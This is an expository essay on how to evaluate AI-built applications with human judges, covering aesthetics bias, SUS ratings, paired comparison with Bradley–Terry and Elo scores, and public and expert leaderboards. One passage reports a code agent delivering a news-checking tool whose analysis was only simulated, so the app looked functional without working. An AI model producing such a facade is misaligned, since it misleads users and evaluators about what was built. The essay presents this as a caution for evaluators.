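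In 1995, Kurosu and Kashimura asked 26 designers, engineers and secretaries to arrange the same buttons and displays into layouts for a cash machine. According to *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, 252 people then rated the layouts. The layouts they found more beautiful also tended to look easier to use (a correlation of 0.59). Features meant to make the machine easier to use in practice were much less closely related to how easy it looked. Nobody had operated the machines, so the ratings reflect only first impressions.

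In *What is beautiful is usable*, Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000) had 132 engineering students rate nine layouts of a simulated cash machine and then carry out 11 tasks on it. Each student used a layout that they had rated high, medium or low for beauty. For half of the students, the researchers added long delays and buttons that did not respond to the first press, which raised the average time per task from 23.5 to 37.5 seconds. Afterwards, students with better-looking layouts rated the machine as easier to use, although they had not completed the tasks any faster. The added faults had no statistically detectable effect on the ratings.

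In two later experiments, though, looks did not affect how usable people thought a website was. In *Is beautiful really usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012), 80 people each used one of four versions of an online shop, which varied separately in looks and ease of use. People found the shop less attractive after using a version that was hard to use. The 2019 experiment also used four versions of its medical website. The versions that were harder to use got lower SUS scores, but the plainer ones did not.

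The difference may come from how much each experiment varied the looks. Tractinsky and colleagues compared layouts that the students had rated 8.3 and 2.1 out of 10 on average. The two designs of the medical website averaged 5.3 and 2.2, so that experiment compared an ordinary design with an ugly one. The faults also differed. A slow cash machine still dispenses the money, but the harder-to-use version of the medical website put pages under unclear labels, and many people never found the right page. Good looks can probably make people somewhat more forgiving of small annoyances, but they seem less likely to make up for a fault that keeps people from doing what they came to do.

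Even in the 2019 experiment, people who found a given version attractive tended to find it usable as well, perhaps only because some people rate everything highly. So an evaluator who finds the same pattern in a survey of generated applications can't conclude that an application's looks caused people to rate it as easy to use.

How people judge an application may depend on more than its looks. *How Warm-Glow Alters the Usability of Technology* (2025) found that the pleasant feeling people get from doing something good affected ratings of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

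### When an application looks finished but doesn't work

People can only mark an application down for a fault they notice. On the medical website, participants clicked "Task Complete" when they thought they had finished, and nobody told them whether they were right. With the harder versions, they got an average of about 0.4 of the three tasks right, and with the easier versions about 1.3. Over the four days, they gave higher SUS scores but did not get more tasks right. They gave up less often and ended more tasks on the wrong page. Their scores probably reflected whether they believed they had succeeded.

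People can make the same mistake with generated applications. A judge has a chance to notice the dead controls that Guo and colleagues found, but the fault in one of AgileGen's applications was harder to detect. Asked for a tool that evaluates the credibility of news articles, AgileGen built pages where a user could upload an article, press a button and read the result, but it only simulated the analysis. Zhang and colleagues considered this a reasonable foundation for a real tool. However, a judge who believed the result could honestly rate the application as clear, fast and dependable.

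Evaluators therefore need to check the outcome themselves and consider when the person giving the rating will learn of it. Suppose the habit tracker displays "Saved!" but loses the tick. If the flatmate fills in the questionnaire straight away, the rating will reflect the message. Reloading the page and looking for the tick should be one of the tasks, so that the rating reflects the loss. The evaluator shouldn't point out the loss beforehand, because Brooke and Schrepp both want people to answer before any discussion with the evaluator.

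An application can also look worse than it works. AgileGen often used grey placeholders instead of pictures, and Zhang and colleagues think this could lower the visual scores of applications whose functions were complete. In a game about catching insects, the missing pictures also made it hard to tell what the game was about.

### What a short session misses

Brief sessions can help predict people's later opinions. Brooke describes work by the usability researcher Jeff Sauro in which SUS scores after five or six seconds were very similar to those after extended use, although scores after about ten minutes were different, for reasons that remain unclear. Tractinsky and colleagues cite a study which found that people's first impressions of a system's ease of use correlated with their satisfaction four months later. But an opinion that lasts for months may still be a poor guide to whether the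 application works.

Learning an application takes repeated use. One SUS statement is that most people would learn to use the system quickly, and after half an hour, a person's rating of it is a guess. On the medical website, people got faster over the four days, which someone who judged only the first day would have missed. They might also miss a feature that gets worse with time, such as a charming animation that becomes annoying by the hundredth time. When evaluators compare a new version with an established one, Schrepp advises waiting until people are used to the new one, because irritation at the change can lower the scores.

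For accessibility, the choice of judges matters more than the length of the session. Blind people often use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. If the agent did not label the tracker's controls, a blind judge might hear only "button, button, button". A sighted judge with a mouse could use the tracker for a month without noticing that the labels were missing.

Some faults only appear over time. A streak counter that fails to count the second day won't show the fault on the first. A counter might also work for weeks and then reset when the clocks change. Testers can catch some of these faults by changing the date on the device, but that won't reveal a database that slows down as it fills up.

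Users may never notice security faults. The tracker could work perfectly for both flatmates while letting any stranger read their habits by changing a number in the page's address. *Vibe Coding* (2025) warns that AI-generated code often contains vulnerabilities, though it relies partly on press reports and on models that are now old. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) gives better evidence that people who request applications often don't look for such problems. It examined 518 first-hand accounts from 101 informal sources and found that many vibe coders skipped testing, trusted the code uncritically or left the checking to an AI. People who publish such accounts may not be typical, but an owner's satisfaction is clearly weak evidence that an application is secure, so someone has to inspect the code or try to break in.

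A longer trial could fill some of these gaps. An evaluator could leave the tracker with several households for a month, record missed days and lost ticks, and repeat the same questionnaire at the end. But people drop out. The 2019 experiment analysed only those who completed all four days, and needed a second round of recruiting to reach 117. In a trial of a generated application, the people who leave may well be those who disliked it most. If the evaluator compares everyone's first-day scores with the last-day scores of those who stayed, the average can rise even though nobody has come to like the application more.

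## Should a judge score one application or choose between two?

An evaluator with two versions of the habit tracker can ask a judge to score each one separately, or to use both and say which is better. The method can change which version is judged better. In *From Prompt to Product*, Ortiz and colleagues used both methods with the same people and applications. Replit's applications had the highest average score for ease when people rated them one at a time, but Firebase Studio's won most often when people compared two.

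### How the study worked

The 96 prompts asked for applications in healthcare, law, real estate, finance, government and education. They varied in difficulty, complexity and detail. The prompt for a symptom diary listed every field and button and asked for the newest entries first, while the prompt for a digital pillbox left the layout to the tool. Replit, Bolt and Firebase Studio built 288 applications from these prompts, and the researchers put them all on one hosting service so that they ran under the same conditions.

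The judges needed no technical background. The paper's main text puts the number recruited at 282, but its appendix starts from 828. The researchers kept the 404 people who spent at least 12.5 minutes on the survey and completed fewer than 20 comparisons. Of those, 205 passed a practice trial with one working page and one broken page. Passing required rating the working page, Wikipedia's front page, at least 3 out of 5 for clarity and ease, so the trial could have excluded an attentive person who found that page cluttered.

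Each comparison had three phases. The judge did a set task in application A and rated its clarity and ease, did the same in application B, and then saw the two side by side. In the last phase, the judge said which style was more appealing, which style suited the task better, which application was easier to use overall and which they trusted more. These answers ran from 1 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with 3 for no preference.

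The 205 judges completed 1,986 comparisons, an average of 9.7 each. If they kept to the survey's 15-minute limit, each comparison took about a minute and a half, including time spent using both applications. Their verdicts are therefore close to first impressions.

### Different winners

The table shows each tool's average rating and the share of comparisons it won. The ratings cover only applications that appeared on the judge's screen, and the comparisons cover only the 1,071 cases in which both applications appeared.

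| | Firebase Studio | Bolt | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, rated separately (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| Ease, rated separately (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.81 | 3.85 |
| Easier to use overall | 42.5% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| More trusted | 41.2% | 29.2% | 22.7% |
| More appealing style | 45.5% | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| More appropriate style | 45.1% | 33.9% | 28.9% |

The ratings for clarity hardly differed. Firebase was rated lowest for ease, and its gap with Bolt was the only statistically significant difference the researchers found between ratings. In the comparisons, however, Firebase came first on all four questions and Replit came last.

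The win rates include answers of "no preference" in the total, so Firebase's win rate of 42.5% doesn't mean it lost the other 57.5% of comparisons. The win rates imply that judges had no preference in about 34% of comparisons on overall ease, 39% on trust and 27% on visual appeal.

### Adjusting ratings for judges and prompts

A raw average can be unfair to a tool whose applications happened to go to harsh judges. Ortiz and colleagues corrected for this with a mixed-effects model, which splits each rating into parts:

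rating = baseline + tool + position + judge + prompt + remaining error

The model estimates one value for each tool and one for whether the application came first or second. It also estimates an adjustment for each judge and each prompt, on the assumption that these adjustments follow a bell curve centred on zero. This assumption pulls the adjustments towards zero, especially when they are based on few ratings. For example, a judge who gave only two ratings, both low, is estimated to be only slightly harsh, because the low ratings may be partly due to chance.

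Suppose an average judge would give Bolt's applications 3.8 on an average prompt. A lenient judge adds 0.5, a hard prompt takes off 0.7 and being judged second adds 0.1, so the model predicts a rating of 3.7. If the judge gives a 4, the remaining 0.3 might come from an unusually good application or from the judge being more generous than usual.

The correction assumes that a lenient judge is equally lenient towards every tool, so it can't adjust for a judge who likes the way Firebase's pages look. The model also has no term for the individual application. Each tool built one application per prompt, and the 2,953 usable ratings average about ten per application. If Bolt had a lucky run on one prompt, all ten ratings would reflect the same luck, but the model would treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence about Bolt. The study's margins of error are therefore probably too narrow.

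A paired comparison removes some of these problems without a model. The same judge does the same task in both applications, so a harsh judge or a hard prompt affects both.

### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns many paired choices into one strength score per system. If systems A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that A wins is:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

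A computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The model can then estimate how two systems would compare even if no judge has seen them together, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them.

Many rankings express the gap on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

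With a gap of 50 points, the stronger system should win about 57% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) is 0.571. The expected win rate rises to 64% for a gap of 100 points, 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400 points.

Firebase ranked first on every measure, but its leads were small, even over the lowest-ranked tool. On overall ease, Firebase's Bradley–Terry score was 0.135 and Replit's, the lowest, was −0.134. Multiplying the gap of 0.269 by 174 gives about 47 points on the Elo scale, which corresponds to an expected split of roughly 57 to 43 in Firebase's favor. The widest gap was on trust, where the expected split was 59 to 41.

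The model also assumes that preferences are consistent. If A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can describe circular preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors.

The app-building results seem slightly inconsistent. Ortiz and colleagues also measured the gaps with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when neither side tends to do better and 1 when one side always does. On visual appeal, Firebase led Bolt by 0.212 and Bolt led Replit by 0.166, but Firebase led Replit by only 0.126. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they could also arise if judges noticed different things in different pairs, such as colours in one and layout in another.

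### Is paired comparison the only reliable method?

Ortiz and colleagues conclude that side-by-side comparison is "the only reliable methodology" for a meaningful benchmark of these tools. Their results give the method some support, since 1,071 comparisons separated the tools more clearly than 2,953 ratings did.

Research on other kinds of material also favors comparison. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) had people judge computer-generated gestures by both methods. Comparisons took 25 seconds on average and ratings took 31, and judges agreed with each other more when comparing. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) explains why ratings can be harder to give. People need careful training to learn which score matches which level of quality, whereas almost anyone can say which of two things they prefer. Two flatmates with the same opinion of a habit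 tracker might still give it different scores, one a 3 and the other a 4.

But the tools may have received similar ratings because they differed little. Ortiz and colleagues report 12 effect sizes for the comparisons, and class six as small and six as negligible. The clarity ratings were also fairly precise. The reported difference between Firebase and Bolt, 0.037 points with a p-value of 0.50, implies a 95% range from about 0.14 points in Bolt's favour to 0.07 in Firebase's. Even if the true range is somewhat wider, a large difference in clarity is unlikely.

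When a study finds no difference between two systems, it is worth checking whether it collected enough judgments to detect one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) shows that inconclusive results often come from too few judgments and are not evidence that the systems are equally good. A narrow range of plausible differences around zero is much better evidence of similarity than the lack of a significant result.

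The two methods also used different questions. Ease was the only quality that judges both rated and compared. They rated how easy "this task" was, but when comparing, they chose which application was easier to use overall. Someone could find it simple to add a medicine in the Replit version and still expect the Firebase version to be easier in general. Nobody rated trust or appearance separately, so the study can't show whether ratings of those qualities would have differed between the tools.

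Appearance could explain part of the reversal on ease. In the comparison phase, judges could see both designs, and the researchers list the two questions about style before those about ease and trust. A judge who had just chosen the better-looking application might have favoured it again on the next question. The reversal could also be partly due to chance. Firebase's lower rating for ease had a p-value of 0.029, but it was one of four such differences between the tools' ratings, and the chance of at least one false positive rises with each test.

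A method can find a difference between applications and still be unreliable, giving a different result when repeated. Even a reliable method may consistently pick up a preference for attractive pages without measuring which application works better. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, the two methods ranked the same items, but their rankings were only moderately correlated. At least one method must have been missing something, but the correlation doesn't show which.

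Ratings can work well when they are averaged over enough people. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated how well captions described images. Their individual scores varied, but their average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the reference scores. Eight judges might not be enough for applications, because using an application is more demanding than reading a caption.

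### A ranking from September 2025

The comparisons exclude every pair in which an application failed to appear, so they leave out many of the worst failures. When only one application appeared, most users would have had an easy choice. Applications appeared at similar rates for all three tools (66.6% of showings for Bolt, 69.1% for Firebase and 70.2% for Replit), so counting a missing application as a loss would probably have narrowed Firebase's lead without reversing it.

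The ranking is also based on only one run per prompt. Another run on the same 96 prompts could have changed the size of Firebase's lead, and the study has no data on how much.

Quome paid for the study, all seven authors list it as an affiliation, and the applications ran on its hosting service. The appendix explains how the researchers prepared applications from Firebase, Replit, Bolt and Quome for hosting, but the paper gives no results for the Quome applications. So a company with a related product chose which tools to compare and which results to publish, though this is not evidence of bias towards Firebase.

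The study's methods will stay useful for longer than its advice about which tool to choose, because the ranking describes three products as they were in September 2025. The researchers built the Firebase applications around September 5 and the others around September 28. According to Google's *Firebase Studio sunset and project migration*, Firebase Studio, the winning product, stopped accepting new users on June 22, 2026, and will shut down on March 22, 2027.

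### What a preference leaves out

Suppose both versions of the habit tracker lose the flatmates' data every night, but one has a nicer calendar. Most judges who know about the fault could still prefer the one with the nicer calendar, and they would be right, even though neither version is any good as a habit tracker.

Bradley–Terry scores have the same limitation. As Fang and colleagues explain, the model depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes none of the predictions. A win rate of 57% could describe two excellent applications or two terrible ones. If every tool improved equally over a year, their relative scores would show no progress.

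The study's separate ratings averaged between 3.68 and 3.96 out of 5, which suggests that people found the applications reasonably clear and easy when they appeared. But an application appeared in only 68.6% of showings, which neither the ratings nor the comparisons capture. That failure rate matters more to someone deciding whether to use any of these tools than Firebase's lead over Replit does.

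### Forced choices, ties and "both are bad"

On the simplest ballot, judges must choose either A or B. This can reveal a slight preference that a judge would otherwise not bother to report. But a judge with no preference has to guess, and a judge who sees two blank pages still has to pick a winner. Random guesses pull the result towards 50%, which makes a real difference harder to see. If unsure judges tend to pick the application on the left, their guesses will also favour whichever system appears there more often.

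Allowing ties avoids these guesses, but the evaluator then has to decide how to count them, because the basic Bradley–Terry model covers only wins and losses. A common solution, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), is to count each tie as half a win for both sides. Suppose 100 judges compare two habit trackers, and 40 prefer A, 25 prefer B and 35 have no preference. If the evaluator leaves out the ties, A wins 40 of 65 choices, or 61.5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 82 Elo points. If each tie counts as half a win, A gets 57.5% and the gap falls to about 53 points. Both figures are valid, so an evaluator who reports only one should explain how they counted ties.

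Other versions of the model estimate the chance of a tie directly. The Rao–Kupper model, for example, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Ties are therefore more likely between systems with similar scores, as they are in the Davidson model.

A draw may not mean that two models are equally good. Tang and colleagues studied votes from Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in their three datasets were draws. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. Whether the two models had similar overall ratings had little effect on the likelihood of a draw. Rating systems also predicted results 1 to 3% better, in relative terms, when they ignored draws while updating the ratings.

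When two generated applications tie, the reason may often be that the prompt was too simple to show a difference between the tools. Two tools might both build a good one-page pill reminder, leaving a judge no reason to prefer either. The same tools could still differ greatly on a hospital booking system.

Lee, however, found that ties were concentrated among pairs of models whose votes split almost evenly. The two findings may be compatible, because Lee measured closeness by each pair's head-to-head votes, while Tang and colleagues used the models' overall ratings. An evaluator can look for both explanations by reporting ties separately for each prompt and each pair of tools.

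A tie still doesn't distinguish "both are good" from "neither is usable". Arena's ballot therefore has a fourth option, for judges who think both answers are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), 17.0% of votes went to this option and 18.7% to ties. Their total, 35.7%, is within the range of draws that Tang and colleagues report, so some of those draws may have come from judges who thought both answers were bad. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each answer but keeps "both bad" as a separate outcome.

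How often voters reject both answers depends on the setting. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day event, held at a conference and online, that used the same four options. Voters chose a winner in 1,003 of the 1,291 valid votes, called a tie in 159 and rejected both answers in 129 (10.0%). This share isn't directly comparable with Arena's 17.0%, because the voters, questions and models all differed.

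### Recording preference and acceptability together

Even with a four-option ballot, a vote for A could mean that the judge thinks A is excellent or only that it is the less bad of two failures. A judge who votes "both are bad" might still have a strong preference that the ballot doesn't record, and knowing it would help a developer decide which version to repair.

Evaluators can avoid both problems by asking two separate questions. After using each application, the judge says whether it is good enough for its purpose. After using both, the judge says which is better, with "no preference" as an option. For the habit tracker, the first question could be "Would you use this to track your habits for the next month?" It would fit at the end of each of the first two phases in the procedure that Ortiz and colleagues used. Asking it before the side-by-side view should reduce the risk that a bad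 rival makes a mediocre application seem acceptable, although the judge will still remember the first application when rating the second.

Whether a judge finds an application acceptable depends on their acceptance threshold, the quality they require before calling it good enough. One flatmate might accept a tracker with an ugly calendar while the other refuses to use it, and thresholds may also rise over time. A preference between two applications depends less on the threshold, because a strict judge and a lenient one can agree on which is better. But only acceptability judgments can show that most people would use neither.

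Suppose 57% of judges prefer version A to version B. If 90% find A acceptable and 88% find B acceptable, the flatmates could reasonably take whichever is cheaper. If only 12% find A acceptable and 10% find B acceptable, they should ask for another version.

The extra questions take time, but evaluators can save some by skipping comparisons whose outcome they can predict. *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), a study of sensations on the skin, first had people rate every item and then had them compare only items with similar ratings. For the remaining pairs, the researchers assumed that the item with the higher rating would win. This could work for applications too, if the first ratings are accurate enough to identify the obvious winners.

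An application that fails to appear should stay in the results and count as unacceptable. Under that rule, 31% of the showings in the study by Ortiz and colleagues would have counted as unacceptable, although the survey page may have caused some of the failures.

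## Whose verdict should count?

Suppose a designer, a visitor to a public voting site and one of the flatmates each try two versions of the habit tracker. The designer sees at once that the pale grey text will be hard to read outdoors, but doesn't know that the flatmates care mostly about seeing each other's runs. The visitor can say which version is more pleasant to click through. Thousands of visitors together can compare more models than most research teams could afford to test, but few will open the tracker again the next day. The flatmate knows what the tracker is for and will soon learn whether it helps, but may miss a fault that a professional would catch.

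### Professionals

For *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) invited 194 people with professional experience of design or web development to compare pages built by ten commercial tools. The panel included 127 designers, 117 researchers and 111 web developers, and members could name more than one role. Only 21 had used an AI tool to build a website or application, so few could have had a favourite based on experience.

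GPT-5 wrote the 30 prompts as client briefs of 150 to 180 words, covering marketing pages, blogs, portfolios, online shops and local services. Each brief gave a goal, such as taking bookings, and a sentence on the brand's character, but no instructions about layout. Twenty were for websites and ten for web applications that save data. None involved a login, because the researchers didn't want account screens to affect the verdicts.

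Each tool had up to two attempts per brief, with up to two repairs per attempt if the page would not display. The researchers kept the first result that displayed in full, so the ranking leaves out how often each tool failed. Failure rates were a large part of what Ortiz and colleagues found.

The experts saw two results for the same brief, in random left–right order and without the tools' names. They had to view each page in full screen before answering "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?", and they could not choose a tie. Jung and colleagues worded the question this way because they feared that "Which do you like more?" would bring out personal taste instead of professional standards.

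The researchers asked each expert for 60 votes but received an average of 21, for a total of 4,075. The ten tools form 45 pairs, which makes 1,350 match-ups across the 30 briefs, so each match-up received about three votes on average.

Jung and colleagues ranked the tools with TrueSkill, a rating system designed for games. Like the Bradley–Terry model, it turns choices into strength scores, but it updates them after every vote and tracks the uncertainty of each score. On each brief, every tool started with a score of 25 and an uncertainty (a standard deviation) of 8.33. After a vote, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger if the result is surprising or the scores are still uncertain. With TrueSkill's default settings, the winner of a first vote between two new tools rises to 29.2, the loser drops to 20.8, and the uncertainty of both shrinks to 7.2. A tool's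 overall score is its average over the 30 briefs.

| Tool | Score | 95% interval | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchids | 30.12 | 26.61–33.55 | 67.5% |
| Figma Make | 27.46 | 24.11–30.81 | 57.1% |
| Lovable | 27.14 | 23.77–30.51 | 54.8% |
| Anything | 25.46 | 22.15–28.77 | 51.2% |
| Bolt | 24.44 | 21.15–27.73 | 48.9% |
| Magic Patterns | 24.23 | 20.90–27.56 | 47.0% |
| Same.new | 23.57 | 20.24–26.90 | 45.8% |
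| Base44 | 23.47 | 20.16–26.78 | 47.4% |
| v0 | 22.24 | 18.87–25.61 | 41.2% |
| Replit | 20.95 | 17.56–24.34 | 38.9% |

Orchids won ten percentage points more of its votes than Figma Make did, but its interval overlaps those of seven other tools, all except v0 and Replit. Two tools can differ even when their intervals overlap, but if these intervals are right, Orchids's lead over Figma Make could easily be chance.

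The intervals may be too wide, though. Each tool was in about 27 votes per brief. With the default settings, that many votes would reduce the uncertainty of its score on a single brief to roughly 1.6. Averaging 30 of these scores should make the uncertainty of the overall score several times smaller, but the published figure is about 1.7. The experts may therefore have separated the tools better than the table suggests, at least for these 300 pages. Running the tools again could still change the order.

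Figma Make's second place is also hard to interpret because the tool accepted at most 500 characters, so the researchers had ChatGPT shorten every brief for it. A shorter brief may omit a requirement, which would count against the result if the experts noticed. It may also leave the tool freer to make a simple, attractive page. The votes can't show which effect was larger.

The study also had no pages made by human designers, and the experts had to pick a winner from every pair, so the votes don't show whether even Orchids's work was good enough for a client. Jung and colleagues therefore make no claim about how the tools compare with professional designers. They also limit their claims to visual craft, leaving out loading time, accessibility and code quality.

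The experts' main disadvantage was that they had no client to ask. They could judge whether a booking page looked like competent work, but not whether the owner of the business would have wanted it.

### Voters on public sites

WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, let anyone request an application and judge the results. Its operator, Arena, was then known for ranking chat models by public vote. According to Arena, a visitor typed a prompt, such as a request for a simple chess game, and two models each wrote an application that ran in the browser. The visitor tried both without knowing which models had written them, then chose one, called a tie or rejected both. Arena used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking.

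Each model had to write a single file of React code in TypeScript, style it with a toolkit called Tailwind and fit it into the Next.js framework. Soon after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison remarked in *WebDev Arena* that the site was in effect testing React, TypeScript and Tailwind. The results could not show whether a model was better at another framework.

Even the output format that Arena required affected scores. When Arena tested the same models with and without it, they scored 13 to 89 points higher without it. On the Elo scale, an 89-point gap means an expected win rate of about 62%, so a voter who preferred one application could have been responding partly to the format.

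In November 2025, Arena replaced this system with Code Arena. Models now work as agents that create and edit files over many steps, and voters can watch them build the application. Arena wants voters to consider how the application looks, whether it works, whether it is clear and responsive, and whether it matches the request. Voters still give one overall verdict, so a vote doesn't record which of these factors decided it. Arena started a new ranking without the old votes because the scoring and the conditions had changed.

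Two later changes made the tasks more realistic. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has ranked single-page HTML work separately from multi-file React applications since February 2026, and it added a ranking for full-stack applications in July. Arena explains in its announcement that such applications can have databases and login pages. The shared habit tracker needs both, so the earlier front-end rankings were a poor guide to which model should build it.

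### How many votes, and how certain are the ranks?

On December 4, 2026, the HTML ranking from Arena (2026) included 165 models and 218,358 votes. GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 1,854 points, 18 more than GPT-6.2 Sol, which gives it an expected win rate of about 53% against Sol. The overall ranking, which covers more than HTML, already had 391,241 votes for 90 models on June 19.

Arena also calculates a range of plausible ranks for each model. It redraws the votes at random many times, refits the scores each time and uses the spread as a margin of error. In Arena's February 12, 2026 ranking, based on 151,146 votes for 41 models, the top two models had 1,567 and 1,560 points, with margins of 17 and 15, so either could have been first. The model in sixth place had 1,449 points, give or take 16, so its score might have been as high as 1,465. Its plausible ranks ran from fourth to eleventh. Fourth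 was the best because only three models had scores above 1,465 even at the bottom of their own ranges.

These ranges cover chance variation in the votes but can't show whether the right people voted. The policy published by LMArena (2025), as the company was then called, allows any user to rate models, so the voters are people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI models. They are probably more curious about AI than most people who need a booking page or a pill reminder, and collecting more votes from the same kind of visitor won't correct for that.

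Some of their requests are also unusual. Arena sorted more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts into seven overlapping categories. The largest, with about 29% of prompts, asks for something modelled on a known product or interface, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. Simulations make up 15%. Models ranked differently across categories, so an overall rank depends on the mix of requests visitors happened to make. For example, GPT-5.5 did especially well on games and simulations, while Meta's Muse Spark stood out on marketing sites and consumer products.

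Public voters are not always requesters, because many WebDev Arena visitors clicked on a sample prompt instead of typing their own. When Arena removed the repeated prompts, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473. The ranking hardly changed, which suggests that the repetition had not distorted it much. Still, someone who clicks on a ready-made request for a chess game has no particular chess game in mind, so they can't say whether the application is the one they wanted.

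Visitors to WebDev Arena seem to have been quite ready to reject what they saw, as 18% of votes went to "both bad". Arena attributes many of these votes to code that would not compile or that relied on missing libraries. Voters are well placed to notice such failures, but not ones that take days to appear.

Another measure from the same company gives some idea of what a quick vote can miss. In the December HTML ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 were one point apart, in fifth and sixth place. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which uses records of people's working sessions with coding agents, put Fable 5.2 first on November 22, 107 points ahead of Opus 5.5. The tasks and Fable's settings differed, so neither ranking disproves the other. But someone choosing a model for long coding jobs would learn more from the *Coding Index*.

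### Can companies or a few votes change the ranking?

The best-known criticism of public rankings concerns Arena's chat votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million votes and found that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and then publish only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

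Reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result, even if the models are identical. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 16 points. The luckiest version will on average score about 16 points too high. If the company could publish that score and withdraw the others, it would gain about 16 points without improving the model.

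Singh and colleagues also found that companies received unequal amounts of data. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data from the votes and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available weights shared 29.7%. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from Arena prompts. A company with more data can therefore tune a model to what Arena's visitors like, though that may not help other users.

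Arena had also quietly withdrawn 205 of 243 public models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Withdrawals can make Bradley–Terry scores less reliable, because models present at different times met different opponents and prompts. The researchers urged Arena to publish every score permanently, limit private tests, choose models for voting by a fair rule, retire different types of model at equal rates and announce every removal.

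LMArena disputed parts of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it wrote that all developers may test several versions and that the advantage from selection "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. It promised to mark retired models and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. According to The Decoder, the company also denied that submitting many versions automatically gives an advantage. In September 2025, LMArena introduced a "preliminary" label and began to remove votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

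If the chosen version scored 16 points too high by luck, new votes will lower its score. But they won't remove an advantage that comes from picking the version that best suits Arena's visitors, because later visitors will probably like it too. Willison objected that the company's first reply also ignored what the public loses when a developer hides its weaker results. Singh and colleagues studied chat models up to April 2025, so their findings don't show that companies have done the same in Code Arena, but they are a reason to ask how many versions a company tried.

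In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the winner. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking. In WebDev Arena, removing 18 of 10,501 votes swapped first and second place. In a set of chat votes, it took only two of 57,477. In both of those two votes, a leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th.

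The results are less alarming than they look because the researchers chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing 18 votes at random would usually change little. When two competitors are almost level, a few results will decide their order. Using the same method, the researchers found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games would reverse the order of the top two NBA teams, and few people would conclude from this that basketball results are meaningless.

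A ranking based on expert judgments was much more stable. In MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions for chat models, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.74%, to change which model ranked first. They think the experts and the questions may explain this. MT-bench also included only six models, so the top two may have been further apart. The comparison doesn't establish that experts would make a ranking of generated applications more stable. It makes sense for readers of Code Arena to treat models with nearby scores as tied.

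### The person who asked for it

Only the requester can say whether an application is what they wanted. In *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026), participants judged applications built from their own ideas, including bookkeeping tools, a digital companion and a reader for research news.

In AppLooper, one AI agent builds an application while several others check it. Some act as likely users, one looks for technical faults, and one compares changes with what the requester has said. The researchers compared it with a simpler system that had one building agent and one independent evaluator. Both systems were built on Claude Code, used the same model, and started from the same written requirements, which the participant had confirmed.

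Each participant received one application from each system, could try early versions and ask for changes, and had to test the main functions before approving or rejecting the result. The median time from creating the two projects to the last decision was 1.36 days, far longer than the minute and a half per comparison in the survey by Ortiz and colleagues. Afterwards, the participants answered two questionnaires.

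The analysis included 30 of the 33 people with questionnaire records. The researchers excluded the other three because these people had declared their own judgments biased or had given too little information. Most participants had little technical experience, with an average self-rating of 1.5 out of 5 for programming.

| Question | AppLooper | Simpler system | No clear preference | Adjusted p-value |
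|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which finished application is better? | 20 | 3 | 7 | 0.002 |
| Which did you trust more when deciding on release? | 16 | 3 | 11 | 0.013 |
| Which system would you use again? | 16 | 5 | 9 | 0.053 |
| Which system was easier to understand? | 12 | 8 | 10 | 0.503 |

The p-values exclude people with no clear preference and include a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study tests several outcomes. The result for preference is fairly solid, but the result for trust is weaker. Its p-value rose to 0.128 when He and colleagues divided the undecided participants between the two systems.

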